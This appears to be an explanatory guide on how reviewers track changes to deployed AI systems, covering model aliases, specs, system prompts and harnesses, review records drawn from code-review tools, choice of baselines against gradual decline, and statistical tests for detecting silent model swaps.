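# Tracking What Has Changed Since the Last Review of an AI System

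## What changes when an AI system is updated, and what a reviewer needs to know

Companies keep changing AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude while people use them. They retrain the models, rewrite the instructions that steer them, adjust default settings and withdraw old versions, often several times a month. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party copy of OpenAI's announcements, has ten entries dated between 14 October and 24 November 2026. A reviewer who found ChatGPT acceptable for a school or a clinic in September cannot assume in December that it still is. Change tracking means finding out how the version now running differs from the one reviewed, and judging whether the earlier approval still holds.

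The reviewer is the person who has to make that judgement. Reviewers may work inside the developer, on a safety or product team, or for a customer, a regulator or a research group. The baseline is the version a reviewer compares against, and a diff shows what someone added, removed or altered between the baseline and the current version. Programmers have had tools that produce diffs of text since the 1970s, but only some of what changes in an AI system is text, and outsiders can see only some of that text.

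### The parts that can change separately

The central part of an AI system is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Nobody, including the developer, can read them as text. For most commercial models, only the developer and perhaps a cloud company that hosts the model have the weights. But anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

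A customer normally sees a model's name rather than its weights. The name may refer to a snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version of a model, or it may be an alias, which the provider can point to a different snapshot. For example, OpenAI's alias chat-latest refers to whichever "Instant" model ChatGPT currently uses, and the company updated it on 24 June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. A business whose software called chat-latest got a different model that day without changing its own code.

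The model specification is the developer's written statement of how its models should behave. Examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which was released in full as *Claude's Constitution* (2026). The specification is the easiest part to inspect because it is prose, and the public, customers and regulators can all read the same text. It is also easy to compare with earlier versions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already written at length about an earlier Model Spec, so for *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) he had a comparison document made and worked from that.

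A specification is a statement of intent, however. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually writes the spec zero to three months ahead of what its models do, and that the spec covers the model, not the whole product. Training can lag behind a revision or teach something the revision rules out. Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) concludes that how closely the models follow the October 2026 revision can be checked only in use.

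The system prompt, the instructions a deployed model receives before the user's first message, is also ordinary prose. Access to it depends on who wrote it. A business that builds on a developer's API, the interface through which its software calls the model, writes its own prompt and can read all of it. For the company's own apps, Anthropic's *System prompts* page gives one version of the core prompt for each current model, the one used in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic does not publish the other versions, including those for chats with web search on. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 22 January 2026 announce a new "personality system prompt" for GPT-5.2 Instant and describe its effect, a more conversational tone, but do not include the text.

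The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, settings and prompts. The developer's engineers can read all of it as code and configuration files, but customers mostly see switches and menus, and different customers may see different ones. Anthropic's *Release notes* for August 2026 list memory as on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans and off by default for Team and Enterprise. Two people who correctly report using the same Claude model can therefore be using systems that start to behave differently in the second conversation.

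The tests that an approval rests on also change, although they aren't part of the product. A test is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so anyone with access can read most of it. OpenAI published one such set, Model Spec Evals, in March 2026, but developers keep many others private. When a developer revises a test, an old model's score can change even though the model hasn't. OpenAI acknowledges a small effect of this kind in its chart of compliance over time, where it measured older models against newer policies.

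Regulators can read the same public pages as everyone else, and can also request whatever the law or an agreement with the developer entitles them to. In principle, this could include all five parts. But the right to request a prompt is little help to an official who does not know that the prompt has changed.

### Why an unchanged part can act differently

The effect of each of these parts depends on the others. For example, a hypothetical travel insurer runs a help desk on an AI model with the system prompt "Answer briefly and politely." When a customer asks how to claim for a lost suitcase, the model answers in four sentences, one of which gives the filing deadline. The insurer's reviewer reads a few dozen such answers and approves the system. The provider then replaces the model, and the new one answers the same question with a single polite sentence that links to the claim form but omits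 the deadline. A diff of the system prompt shows no change, yet the prompt now has a different effect, because how much a model leaves out when told to answer "briefly" varies from model to model.

Each model behaves a little differently, so Anthropic's engineers retune the harness before each release. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how this tuning went wrong in the spring of 2026. On 4 March, the engineers lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, from high to medium to cut waiting times. On 26 March, they shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for an hour, but a bug made it keep clearing reasoning at every turn. On 16 April, alongside the new and rather wordy Opus 4.7, they added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final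 answers to 100.

Users complained that Claude had become worse. In a sense it had, but customers who used the same models through the API saw no difference. A reviewer who checked only the model's name would have found no change. Several weeks of internal tests on the prompt line had also shown no regression, meaning something that works less well in the new version than in the old one. Engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They took the line out on 20 April.

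Different parts of a system can also change at the same time for different users. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new Model Spec, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents as a reorganisation around five values. On the same day, according to Releasebot, OpenAI made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering for people on free accounts and the cheaper Go plan. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the existing main GPT-6 model and got the update only in the fallback model they use after reaching their message limit. Nothing in the announcements indicates that the new Model Spec caused the change in tone, which a reviewer with a Pro account would not have seen in the main model.

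### The questions a returning reviewer asks

The problem of tracking changes is older than AI. James Tam and Saul Greenberg, computer scientists at the University of Calgary, studied how people keep up with changes that others make to a shared document in their absence. Their 2006 paper, *A framework for asynchronous change awareness in collaborative documents and workspaces*, begins with a case from Canmore, a small town in Canada.

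The town's administrative office had to approve every plan for a new housing subdivision. Developers submitted a plan, the office asked for changes, the developers sent back a revised version, and so on for many rounds. In one of these rounds the developers drew a gate across the main road entrance, to keep outsiders out. The office did not notice and approved that version. The gate came to light only after the developers had built the subdivision with the gate in place, and it then made the front page of the local paper, since many townspeople thought a gated enclave was just what Canmore should not have. The developers replied that they had followed the procedure, had an approved plan, and had even told a member of staff about the gate. The staff answered that the key people had never seen it: it was a visually small mark on a complicated drawing in which much else had changed as well.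 (Psychologists call the failure to notice a visible alteration change blindness.)

Everyone involved may have acted in good faith, and the plan was open to inspection throughout. Two features of this case also apply to AI systems. The approval was for a version, so it covered everything in that version, including what the approvers had missed. The developers also disclosed the change, but to someone other than the people who had to decide.

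Tam and Greenberg argue that people returning to shared work first need to know whether anything has changed since they last looked. This has to be easy to find out. They cite TeamWave, a system of virtual rooms whose users had to log in, enter a room and look around to see whether anyone had altered it. People checked too seldom, overlooked things when they did check, and then grew reluctant to leave anything urgent in a room. Users of Claude Code were in a similar position in early 2026. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, working independently of Anthropic, analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls to show that the tool had shifted from researching first towards editing first. The symptoms she described closely match Anthropic's later account, though that account does not confirm all her claims. Her analysis is impressive, but users should not need to do that much work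 to find out whether a tool has changed.

If the answer is yes, there are six more questions: where, who, what, how, when and why. Most are self-explanatory, but two involve distinctions that matter for AI.

A reviewer who asks how a system has changed may want the process, which is every step from the old state to the new, or the outcome, which is only the differences between the two. In Tam and Greenberg's example, a busy newspaper editor wants the outcome and has no time for the reporter's drafts. Most reviewers of AI systems are in the editor's position, but the outcome alone can mislead. For example, comparing Claude Code's system prompts from 15 April and 21 April would not have revealed the length limit, which was added and removed between those dates and affected four days of users' work.

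The reason for a change can mean the reasoning behind it or what triggered it, but some changes are accidents and have neither. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI deliberately shortened two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT and accidentally shortened a third, Extended. It explained this in an entry dated 4 February, the day it restored the setting, so for 25 days a reviewer could not have learned of the accidental change from OpenAI's announcements.

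The framework also distinguishes between questions about a single item, a person, and the whole workspace. A reviewer of an AI system nearly always needs to ask about the whole workspace, since the approval covers the whole system. Most public records cover one item at a time, with the specification on one page, prompts on another and model releases on a third, so the reader has to put them together.

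The framework provides modest evidence. Its authors reasoned out a checklist and then tried it on their own drawing program, PastDraw, which tracked most of the items only partly or not at all. They did not test whether people who have the answers to the checklist miss fewer changes. The framework also assumes that everyone can open the document, but not everyone can open a model's weights. Still, it is good at exposing gaps, and the table below uses it to look for them in the records that OpenAI and Anthropic publish.

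| Question, put to an AI system | What a reader can learn from public records | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Is anything different since I last looked? | Yes, if the company logged a change; release notes carry dates | Whether a month without entries was a month without changes |
| Where: which part changed, in which product and on which plan? | Usually the product, often the plan, sometimes the part | Whether an update "to improve response style" altered the weights, the prompt or both |
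| Who made the change and who approved it? | The company; for the Model Spec, a general description of how staff propose and approve edits | The team behind a particular change |
| What exactly changed? | The full text of specifications; one core prompt for each current Claude model | The text of other prompts; anything about closed weights beyond a name |
| When? | The date of the announcement | The day the change reached a given user, since many releases roll out gradually |
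| How did the old version become the new one, and how do they differ? | Dated versions of the Model Spec; a sentence or two on a model's new manner | The training steps; a full list of differences in behaviour |
| Why? | Reasons for Model Spec revisions and for some settings | The reasons for most model updates, beyond a remark about what users prefer |

Information about what changed is best for specifications and worst for weights. A reviewer would want roughly the reverse, because the weights do most to determine behaviour. To find out what changed in a closed model, an outsider has to run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results, which is possible only while the old version is still available.

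The table has no row for one item in the framework, readership history, which is Tam and Greenberg's term for who has looked at what. They suggest that when a colleague has seen a change and raised no objection, one may take it as tacit acceptance. Canmore shows that silence does not always mean acceptance, because the office said nothing about the gate only because the people who mattered had not seen it. A company's release notes cannot supply readership history, since the company does not know what each reader has read. Reviewers can answer the opening question about changes "since I last looked" only if they have kept a review state, a record of which version of each part they examined and how closely.

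## Recording what each reviewer has seen and choosing a baseline

The best-developed methods for keeping a review state come from software companies, where programmers read one another's changes before release and the code often changes again while they are reading. The trading firm Jane Street first kept track of its reviews by hand. According to its *Designing a code review tool part 1*, a small group read every line of a few risk-critical systems. For each new release, they read only the differences from the last version they had reviewed, and they recorded their progress in log files. The firm outgrew this method and eventually built a tool called Iron to do the bookkeeping. Jane Street no longer releases Iron's code, which nobody could ever run outside the firm, but it has explained the design in detail.

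### How Iron tracks what a reviewer has read

Jane Street explains Iron with the example of a programmer, Bob, and his reviewer, Alice. The base, B, is the program before Bob's change, and F1 is the program after it. Alice reads the diff from B to F1 and asks for corrections. Bob makes them, which produces F2. Alice then reads only the diff from F1 to F2, because she has already seen most of the diff from B to F2 and people are bad at thinking carefully about things that bore them. Her two readings together cover all the changes from B to F2.

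This works only if the tool has a record of what Alice has read. In a talk on how Jane Street reviews code, one of its programmers describes this record, which the firm calls a "brain". Each reviewer has one for each branch, or separate line of work, such as Bob's. The brain is a diff that starts out empty, and Iron adds each change that Alice accepts. She has finished when her brain matches the branch. Iron stores the text she read and not just a reference to it, because programmers often rewrite a branch's history, and a note that Alice has read change 14 is useless once change 14 no longer exists.

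The base can also change during a review. Suppose a third programmer, Carla, releases her own change while Alice is still reading Bob's. If Bob and Carla edited different lines, software can combine their work automatically. But Alice judged Bob's change in the context of the old program, and she can't be sure that it still makes sense in the new one. Jane Street has no complete solution, because the only sure method would be to forbid all other changes while Alice reads, and that would stop work at a large firm. Jane Street relies instead on automated tests and on checks built into its programming language. The travel insurer faced the same difficulty when its system prompt had a new effect under a new model.

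If Bob and Carla edited the same lines, someone has to combine the two versions by hand, and Alice has to check the result. The table shows a hypothetical example in which they edit the insurer's system prompt.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Base | Answer briefly and politely. |
| Bob's version, which Alice has read | Answer briefly and politely, and always state the filing deadline. |
| Carla's version, already released | Answer politely in under 80 words. |
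| Combined version | Answer politely in under 80 words, and state the filing deadline if there is room. |

Comparing Carla's version with the combined one would show Alice the whole clause about deadlines, most of which she has read before. Comparing Bob's version with the combined one would show her Carla's word limit, which somebody else has already approved. Iron can instead show a diff of diffs, which compares Bob's original change with his current one. Bob used to add "always state the filing deadline" and now adds "state the filing deadline if there is room", so Alice needs to judge the weaker promise.

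Once she has read this, Iron treats her as having approved the change from Carla's version to the combined one, although she never read that diff. This is sound because she knows the original change and how the new one differs from it. But real diffs of diffs are much harder to read than this example. The speaker admits that nobody likes them, and that reviewers often erase Iron's record of what they have read on that branch and start again.

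An approval also depends on how carefully the reviewer read. Jane Street sets a level of scrutiny for each part of its code. Three assigned reviewers closely read every file involved in sending orders to the market, while one person usually checks the traders' display tools for style and basic sanity. If someone raises a file's level, its reviewers have to reread the whole file, even if the text hasn't changed. If Carla's change raises the level of a file that Bob has also edited, and Alice read Bob's edits at the lower level, Iron makes her read them again at the higher level. Otherwise, lightly checked code would enter a file that requires closer scrutiny. The firm met enough subtle cases like this that it wrote a small formal logic, with rules of inference, for deciding when a change counts as reviewed.

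Other tools keep simpler records. In Reviewable, which works with the code-hosting site GitHub, each reviewer marks each file as reviewed at a particular revision and can later ask for only the changes since then. Reviewable's *Code review files* explains that a mark means the reviewer has read that revision and made any comments, not necessarily that the file is ready to release. Google's tool, Critique, also separates reading from approving. Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs explain in *Critique* that reviewers tick a box for each file they have read, and that when the author modifies a file, its box is cleared for everyone. Approval is more durable, so a reviewer can approve a change and trust the author to make small corrections afterwards. This saves time among colleagues, but it would be a poor rule for a regulator reviewing a company's product.

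### Reading the net difference or every step

If Bob adds a line on Monday and deletes it on Thursday, a reviewer who compares that Friday's version with the previous Friday's never sees it. Jane Street considers this an advantage, because someone who reads every small patch spends much of their time on decisions the author has already reversed. Reading patches one by one also leaves it unclear how to review a merge, which can contain changes that appear in neither of the two lines of work being merged.

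The advantage shrinks as the gap between versions grows. Jane Street used to combine many changes into one large release and review them all together. The firm's *Patch review vs diff review revisited* describes how reviewers had to keep a collection of unrelated changes in mind, while the slowest change delayed all the others. A cycle took between a couple of weeks and three months. The firm then gave each change its own branch, with a written description and a stated base, and its main releases began to go out weekly. Reviewers still read net differences, but between versions that were much closer together.

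Even so, a reviewer who looks only at the net difference never sees the versions in between. This hardly matters for an unreleased program, but people use the intermediate versions of AI systems, as they used Claude Code during the four days of its length limit. A reviewer can judge from the net difference whether the current version is acceptable, but anyone investigating a complaint about last month's answers needs the version that was running then.

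Finding the cause of a problem also requires intermediate versions. Programmers often use bisection, in which they test a version halfway between a good one and a bad one, discard the half that can't contain the fault, and repeat. The speaker in the Jane Street talk says that the firm's merge-heavy history makes bisection extremely painful, and considers this a real loss. A reviewer who finds that an AI model has become worse over six updates can identify the update responsible in two or three tests, if someone has kept access to the versions in between.

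### A review record for an AI system

A record for an AI system has to identify all five parts, because the reviewer approved them in combination. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, partly does this in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by listing what OpenAI provided: the final checkpoint (a saved state of the model's weights), a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire on risk. A later reader can tell from this list that METR's findings concern the final model and not an early draft.

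The next table shows what the travel insurer's reviewer might have written on 14 September, with entries invented for illustration.

| Part | Identifier and saved copy | Depth of review | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Dated snapshot name, not the alias; the model's answers to 60 test questions | Read all 60 answers | Gives the filing deadline whenever a customer needs it |
| System prompt | Full text | Read in full | Acceptable |
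| Model specification | Publication date; full text | Read the part on honesty, skimmed the rest | Nothing conflicts with the insurer's rules |
| Harness | Version number; list of tools, memory and reasoning settings | Checked the settings, did not see the code | Acceptable while memory is off |
| Test suite | Version number; questions and scoring rule | Read 20 of the 60 questions | No questions about medical claims |
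| Whole system | All of the above, with the reviewer's name and the date | Tried 15 conversations | Approved for questions about claims, not for deciding them |

The saved copies follow Iron's example of storing content instead of references, because a link to a provider's web page leads to whatever the page says today. The reviewer should also keep the record somewhere they control. *Code Review Can Be Better*, by a programmer at the database company TigerBeetle, criticizes almost every review tool for keeping its review state in a remote database instead of with the code, which ties users to the vendor. The programmer tried storing reviews alongside the code but gave up because each edit to the code could conflict with the comments attached to it. An insurer doesn't have the provider's weights or harness, so it can't store its reviews alongside them.

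The conclusions column matters as much as the identifiers. The next reviewer can see from "Acceptable while memory is off" which later change would undermine the approval. The final row works similarly to Iron's levels of scrutiny. If the insurer decides to let the system settle claims, fifteen conversations are no longer enough, even if all five parts are unchanged.

The analogy with software works well for prompts and specifications, which are text, and fairly well for the harness, but it fails for weights. When a programmer edits one file out of a thousand, Critique clears the ticks on that file only. Weights aren't divided into files. Further training can alter billions of numbers at once, and no one can identify the ones that handle lost suitcases and confirm they are unchanged. Weights therefore have no equivalent of a short diff from F1 to F2, or of a readable diff of diffs. A new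 snapshot clears every tick that rested on the old model's behaviour, and the reviewer has to test the new model before restoring them.

One Jane Street practice that does carry over is saving a program's printed output next to the test that produced it, so that reviewers can read a diff of the output when the program changes. Jane Street's *Ironing out your development style* says the real value of these tests is helping reviewers understand what a change does. The 60 saved answers in the insurer's record serve the same purpose, although a model's wording can vary between runs even when nothing has changed.

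All of this assumes that the model stays fixed between updates. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* considers models that keep learning while people use them. Such a model has no fixed version to record in the first row. At best, the reviewer could ask the developer to save a copy at regular intervals and treat each copy as a version, although customers would mostly have used states of the model between those copies.

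### Three possible baselines

A reviewer with a good record of what they have seen can compare the current system with the last version they reviewed, with the last release, or with an anchor version, which stays fixed over many updates. Whether an update passes can depend on which of these baselines the reviewer chooses.

Suppose a model gives safe answers to 95% of the questions in a safety test. The reviewer's rule is that no update may lose more than 2 percentage points. The provider then ships six updates, and each loses 1.5 points. (Real scores also vary by chance, which calls for statistical tests.)

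| Update | Score | Loss since last release | Loss since anchor version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 92.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 90.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 89.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 87.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 86.0 | 1.5 | 9.0 |

Every update passes when compared with the last release, even though the model has lost 9 points and unsafe answers have risen from 5 to 14 in every 100. The second update already fails if the comparison is with the anchor version.

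If the baseline is the last version reviewed, the result depends on how often the reviewer checks. Someone who examines every update compares each one only with the one before, and so passes all six. If the same person skipped two updates and reviewed the third, they would find a loss of 4.5 points and object. Reviewers who check every update can therefore miss a gradual decline, which is a good reason not to rely on this baseline alone.

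Medical statisticians call this kind of decline bio-creep. It can happen when researchers test each new drug only against the last one that passed, and accept it if it is not much worse. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated the same problem for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). They scored each model on sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Their rule for accepting an update was stricter than the one in the example above. The new model could be at most 5 points worse on either measure and had to be better on at least one.

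They then simulated a manufacturer whose updates each lower one measure by 2.5 points and raise the other by 1.25, alternating which measure falls. Each update satisfies the rule, but every two updates lower both measures by 1.25 points. When the simulated regulator compared each update only with the currently approved model, both measures ended up significantly worse than at the start.

A fixed anchor can become too easy to match, as Feng and colleagues showed in another simulation. The models improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Comparing every update with the first model did about as badly as approving everything, because once the models had improved, even bad updates could match the first one. In the safety test, a model could fall from 95% to 79% and still pass against an anchor that scored 80%. Comparing with the current model, the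 policy that had failed in the first simulation, gave the best average performance in this one.

Feng and colleagues propose comparing each update with every version approved so far. In their simulation of gradual decline, this kept bio-creep under control. When a test gives a single score, the reviewer needs to remember only the highest approved score, because a model no more than 2 points below it is also no more than 2 points below any other approved version. However, the simulations used two measures and an unchanging patient population. AI developers revise their tests, and a score from an old test is of little use for judging results on a new one unless someone can run the old model again.

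Under American rules for medical devices, the baseline moves with each clearance. The Food and Drug Administration's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), which covers changes other than software, tells manufacturers to compare a modified device with the most recently cleared version, however many small changes they have made since. When the changes together could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer has to apply again, and the application should also describe any earlier changes that the original application would have covered. This limits how far a device can drift between clearances, but drift can still accumulate over several clearances because each one resets the baseline.

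An AI reviewer can reasonably use all three baselines for different jobs. Comparing with the last version reviewed is best for reading text, because it shows everything new to that reader and nothing else. Comparing with the last release helps trace a problem to a single update. The reviewer should compare safety scores with those of the best approved version, and keep that version's answers in case the provider withdraws it.

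### When reviewers have different baselines

Several people usually review the same system, and they may not have the same version in mind. This happened with the Boeing 737 Max. Early in its development, Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that MCAS, software that can push the aircraft's nose down, would seldom activate, and the FAA did not review it in detail. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) describes a government inspector general's finding that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people responsible for approving pilot training did not. The official who agreed to leave MCAS out of the flight manual believed its design had not changed, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing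 played down MCAS*. The FAA began to re-examine its certification only after a 737 Max crashed in Indonesia.

The official's decision may have been reasonable for the version he had in mind. A shared record listing each reviewer's version would have shown that he and the test pilots were judging different designs.

Outside testers of AI models often start from different versions too, because they get access before the developer has finished. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and that the UK's AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch in September 2025. Someone then has to decide whether the findings apply to the released version. OpenAI's *Scope of testing* says that the company tested a near-final checkpoint of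 its older o1 model, made incremental improvements in following instructions and formats, and judged that the earlier results still applied. That may well have been right, but the developer made this judgement itself, whereas Iron carries Alice's approval forward only after she has read what changed.

Published updates can create the same gap among readers. One of Anthropic's risk reports has a section on how its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons have changed since the previous report. The previous report is the right baseline for someone who read it, but anyone who missed it has to read both reports.

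Staff turnover is harder to handle. In Iron, a new reviewer starts with an empty brain, which is accurate but means they have to read everything. An organisation will often prefer to let a successor begin where the predecessor stopped. It should then record that the successor inherited the earlier conclusions without checking them. Reviewable helps with part of this by letting anyone display what a particular colleague has not yet reviewed. But its function for tidying up long reviews is only guaranteed to keep each person's latest mark, so a team that wants to preserve an anchor version should save it elsewhere.

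The record is also reliable only if reviewers have read what they mark as read. Reviewable has a button that marks all files as reviewed at once, and a tired reviewer of an AI system can just as easily write "read in full" after skimming forty pages. The next diff starts from the marked version, so it leaves out anything the reviewer missed there. If the office in Canmore had compared later plans with the one it approved, the gate would never have shown up as a change. A reviewer who has only skimmed something should record it as skimmed, and the next comparison should start from the last version that someone read properly.

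## Checking which model version is running

The travel insurer's record lists the snapshot its reviewer approved in September. In December, the reviewer needs to know whether the insurer still uses that snapshot to answer customers. The model name in the insurer's software is the easiest thing to check, but it can stay the same while the model behind it changes.

### Why a name does not identify a model

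On 13 January 2026, OpenAI moved five aliases to newer snapshots, including sora-2, the alias for its video model. It also listed the dated names of the older snapshots for customers who wanted to keep using them. The definition of an alias sometimes changes too. In August 2026, OpenAI redefined chat-latest from ChatGPT's Instant model to the latest model available to certain paying subscribers.

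Customers who want a fixed version use a dated model name. But according to its changelog, Google has redirected requests for dated and numbered Gemini versions to other versions several times.

| Date | Name that customers requested | Model that answered from then on | Older version offered in the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2025 | gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 | gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 | None |
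| 26 June 2025 | Both of these dated previews | gemini-2.5-pro | None |
| 13 January 2026 | sora-2 (OpenAI) | sora-2-2025-12-08 | sora-2-2025-10-06 |
| 9 March 2026 | gemini-3-pro-preview | gemini-3.1-pro-preview | None |
| 8 October 2026 | gemini-3.7-flash | gemini-3.8-flash | None |

Three of the redirected Gemini names in the table belonged to previews, which customers might expect to be short-lived. Gemini 3.7 Flash was a full release, but Google redirected its name after only eight weeks.

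Google announced the May 2025 change on the day it happened, but some customers missed it. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one paying customer describes spending hours looking for a fault in their own code. They had assumed the service would return an error if it could not supply the model they asked for. They eventually noticed that the modelVersion field in each response was 05-06, although they had requested 03-25. Techzine reports another developer's complaint that existing prompts and evaluations were no longer reliable because they were now running on a different model.

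Saving this field with every answer takes almost no effort and would have revealed the May redirect immediately. However, the field contains only what the provider reports, and it may not be detailed enough to show how the provider is running the model. Many companies host the same open-weight model, and some save money by quantising it (storing each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16). The quantised copy behaves slightly differently but can keep the same name. During a staged rollout, two customers who request the same model on the same afternoon can also get different versions.

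Version names are no more reliable for models whose weights are published. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) examined 52,227 language models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them. It counted 148 naming practices and found that 40.87% of changes to weight files were reflected in neither the version names nor the documentation. Some publishers distinguish major from minor versions, but the two kinds of release did not differ significantly in the types of change they contained, so a reviewer can't assume that a move from version 1.0 to 1.1 is small.

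### What a hash of the weights proves

The developer's staff, or anyone with an open-weight model, can compare the weight files directly using a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the whole contents of a file. Changing a single number among billions produces a completely different string. If the hash from September matches the one from December, the reviewer can be confident that the two files are identical.

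A hash mismatch is less informative than a match. The developer may have retrained the model, or an engineer may have saved the same weights in a different file format. Reviewers cannot tell from the hash how large the change is.

A matching hash verifies only the weights file. It doesn't show that the server has loaded that file, and it doesn't cover the system prompt, the serving software or sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster for API customers without changing the weights. The hash would have been the same before and after, whether or not the new serving software affected any answers.

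*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 case in which bugs in Anthropic's serving infrastructure made Claude's responses worse. The bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. A hash of the weights would not have revealed them, so an insider should also record hashes of the prompt, the configuration and the serving software, and have the server compute the hash of the weights it has actually loaded.

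Customers can't check the hash of a closed model. Publishing one would still be useful, since an auditor who later gained access could confirm that the developer had kept the same weights.

### A statistical test, step by step

Outsiders usually have to infer a closed model's identity from its answers. Comparing two answers isn't enough, because a model's wording varies from run to run. What a reviewer can compare is the range of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this as follows:

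1. Choose the prompts. They used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
2. Collect about 10 answers per prompt from a trusted reference and the same number from the endpoint, the address where the provider serves the model. Each answer was at most 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).
3. Measure the similarity of each pair of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where both have the same token.
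4. Calculate the distance between the two sets. This is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. It should be close to zero if both sets come from the same model.
5. Mix all the answers together, deal them at random into two new sets, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times to see what distances arise by chance.
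6. Conclude that the models differ if fewer than 5% of the random deals give a distance as large as the real one.

Suppose the insurer asks "Does my policy cover a lost suitcase?" four times in September and four times in December, and compares only the first word of each answer. In September, three answers begin with "Yes" and one with "That". In December, one begins with "Yes" and three with "That". Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they begin with the same word and 0 otherwise. The average similarity is 0.5 within each month and 0.375 between the months, so the distance is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25. This is almost no evidence of a change, because 34 of the 70 possible ways to split the eight answers into two sets of four give a distance at least as large. With 16 answers from each month in the same proportions, only about 1.2% of splits would give a distance at least as large as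 the one observed, which would be fairly good evidence of a change.

A test's power is the share of real changes it detects. Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three quarters of the swaps between closely related models in Meta's Llama family.

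They then compared 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models with the weights Meta had published, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The answers from one of Perplexity's endpoints were about as far from those of the real Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper states that no provider learned of the research before publication.)

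Those failures may not mean that the providers substituted another model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried the same method and found large distances even between copies of the same model, including one from a reputable host. Differences in serving software can evidently cause a false alarm. The test also had very low power to detect quantised versions of smaller models, usually close to the 5% expected by chance. These results are hard to reconcile with the 77.4%, and suggest that a reviewer should try the test on known changes to the model before relying on it.

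Closed models have no published weights to serve as a reference, so the reviewer has to collect answers from the endpoint at the time of approval and compare later answers with those. The insurer saved one answer to each of its 60 questions, so it can't tell how much the approved model's answers varied. It should have saved about ten answers to each.

### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

A model can change on any day, so a monthly test may miss a change for weeks. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a test cheap enough to run every hour. Some providers return log probabilities, numbers that show how likely the model was to choose each of several candidates for the next token. The test sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records these numbers. They fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, partly because servers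 process many customers' requests together. The test therefore compares averages over repeated requests, and shuffles the results as Gao and colleagues do.

The researchers made 290 slightly altered versions of five small models, some with only one step of extra training. Their test gave an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Model Equality Testing. Hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, instead of $146. All the methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of training that changes the weights much less.

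Researchers monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. They set a high threshold for flagging a change, but couldn't check whether the changes were real.

This method works only where the provider returns log probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints did on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. B3IT, a test by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, needs only the text of the answers. It looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two next tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest temperature, a model nearly always picks the highest-scoring token, so most prompts produce the same reply every time, but a border input sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

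If two tokens' scores differ by d, the probability of the higher-scoring one at temperature T is 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)). An exact tie gives 50% at any temperature. If an update moves the scores apart by 0.01, the probability at a temperature of 1 rises only to 50.25%, a change that would take a huge number of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a few requests will show that the replies have stopped varying.

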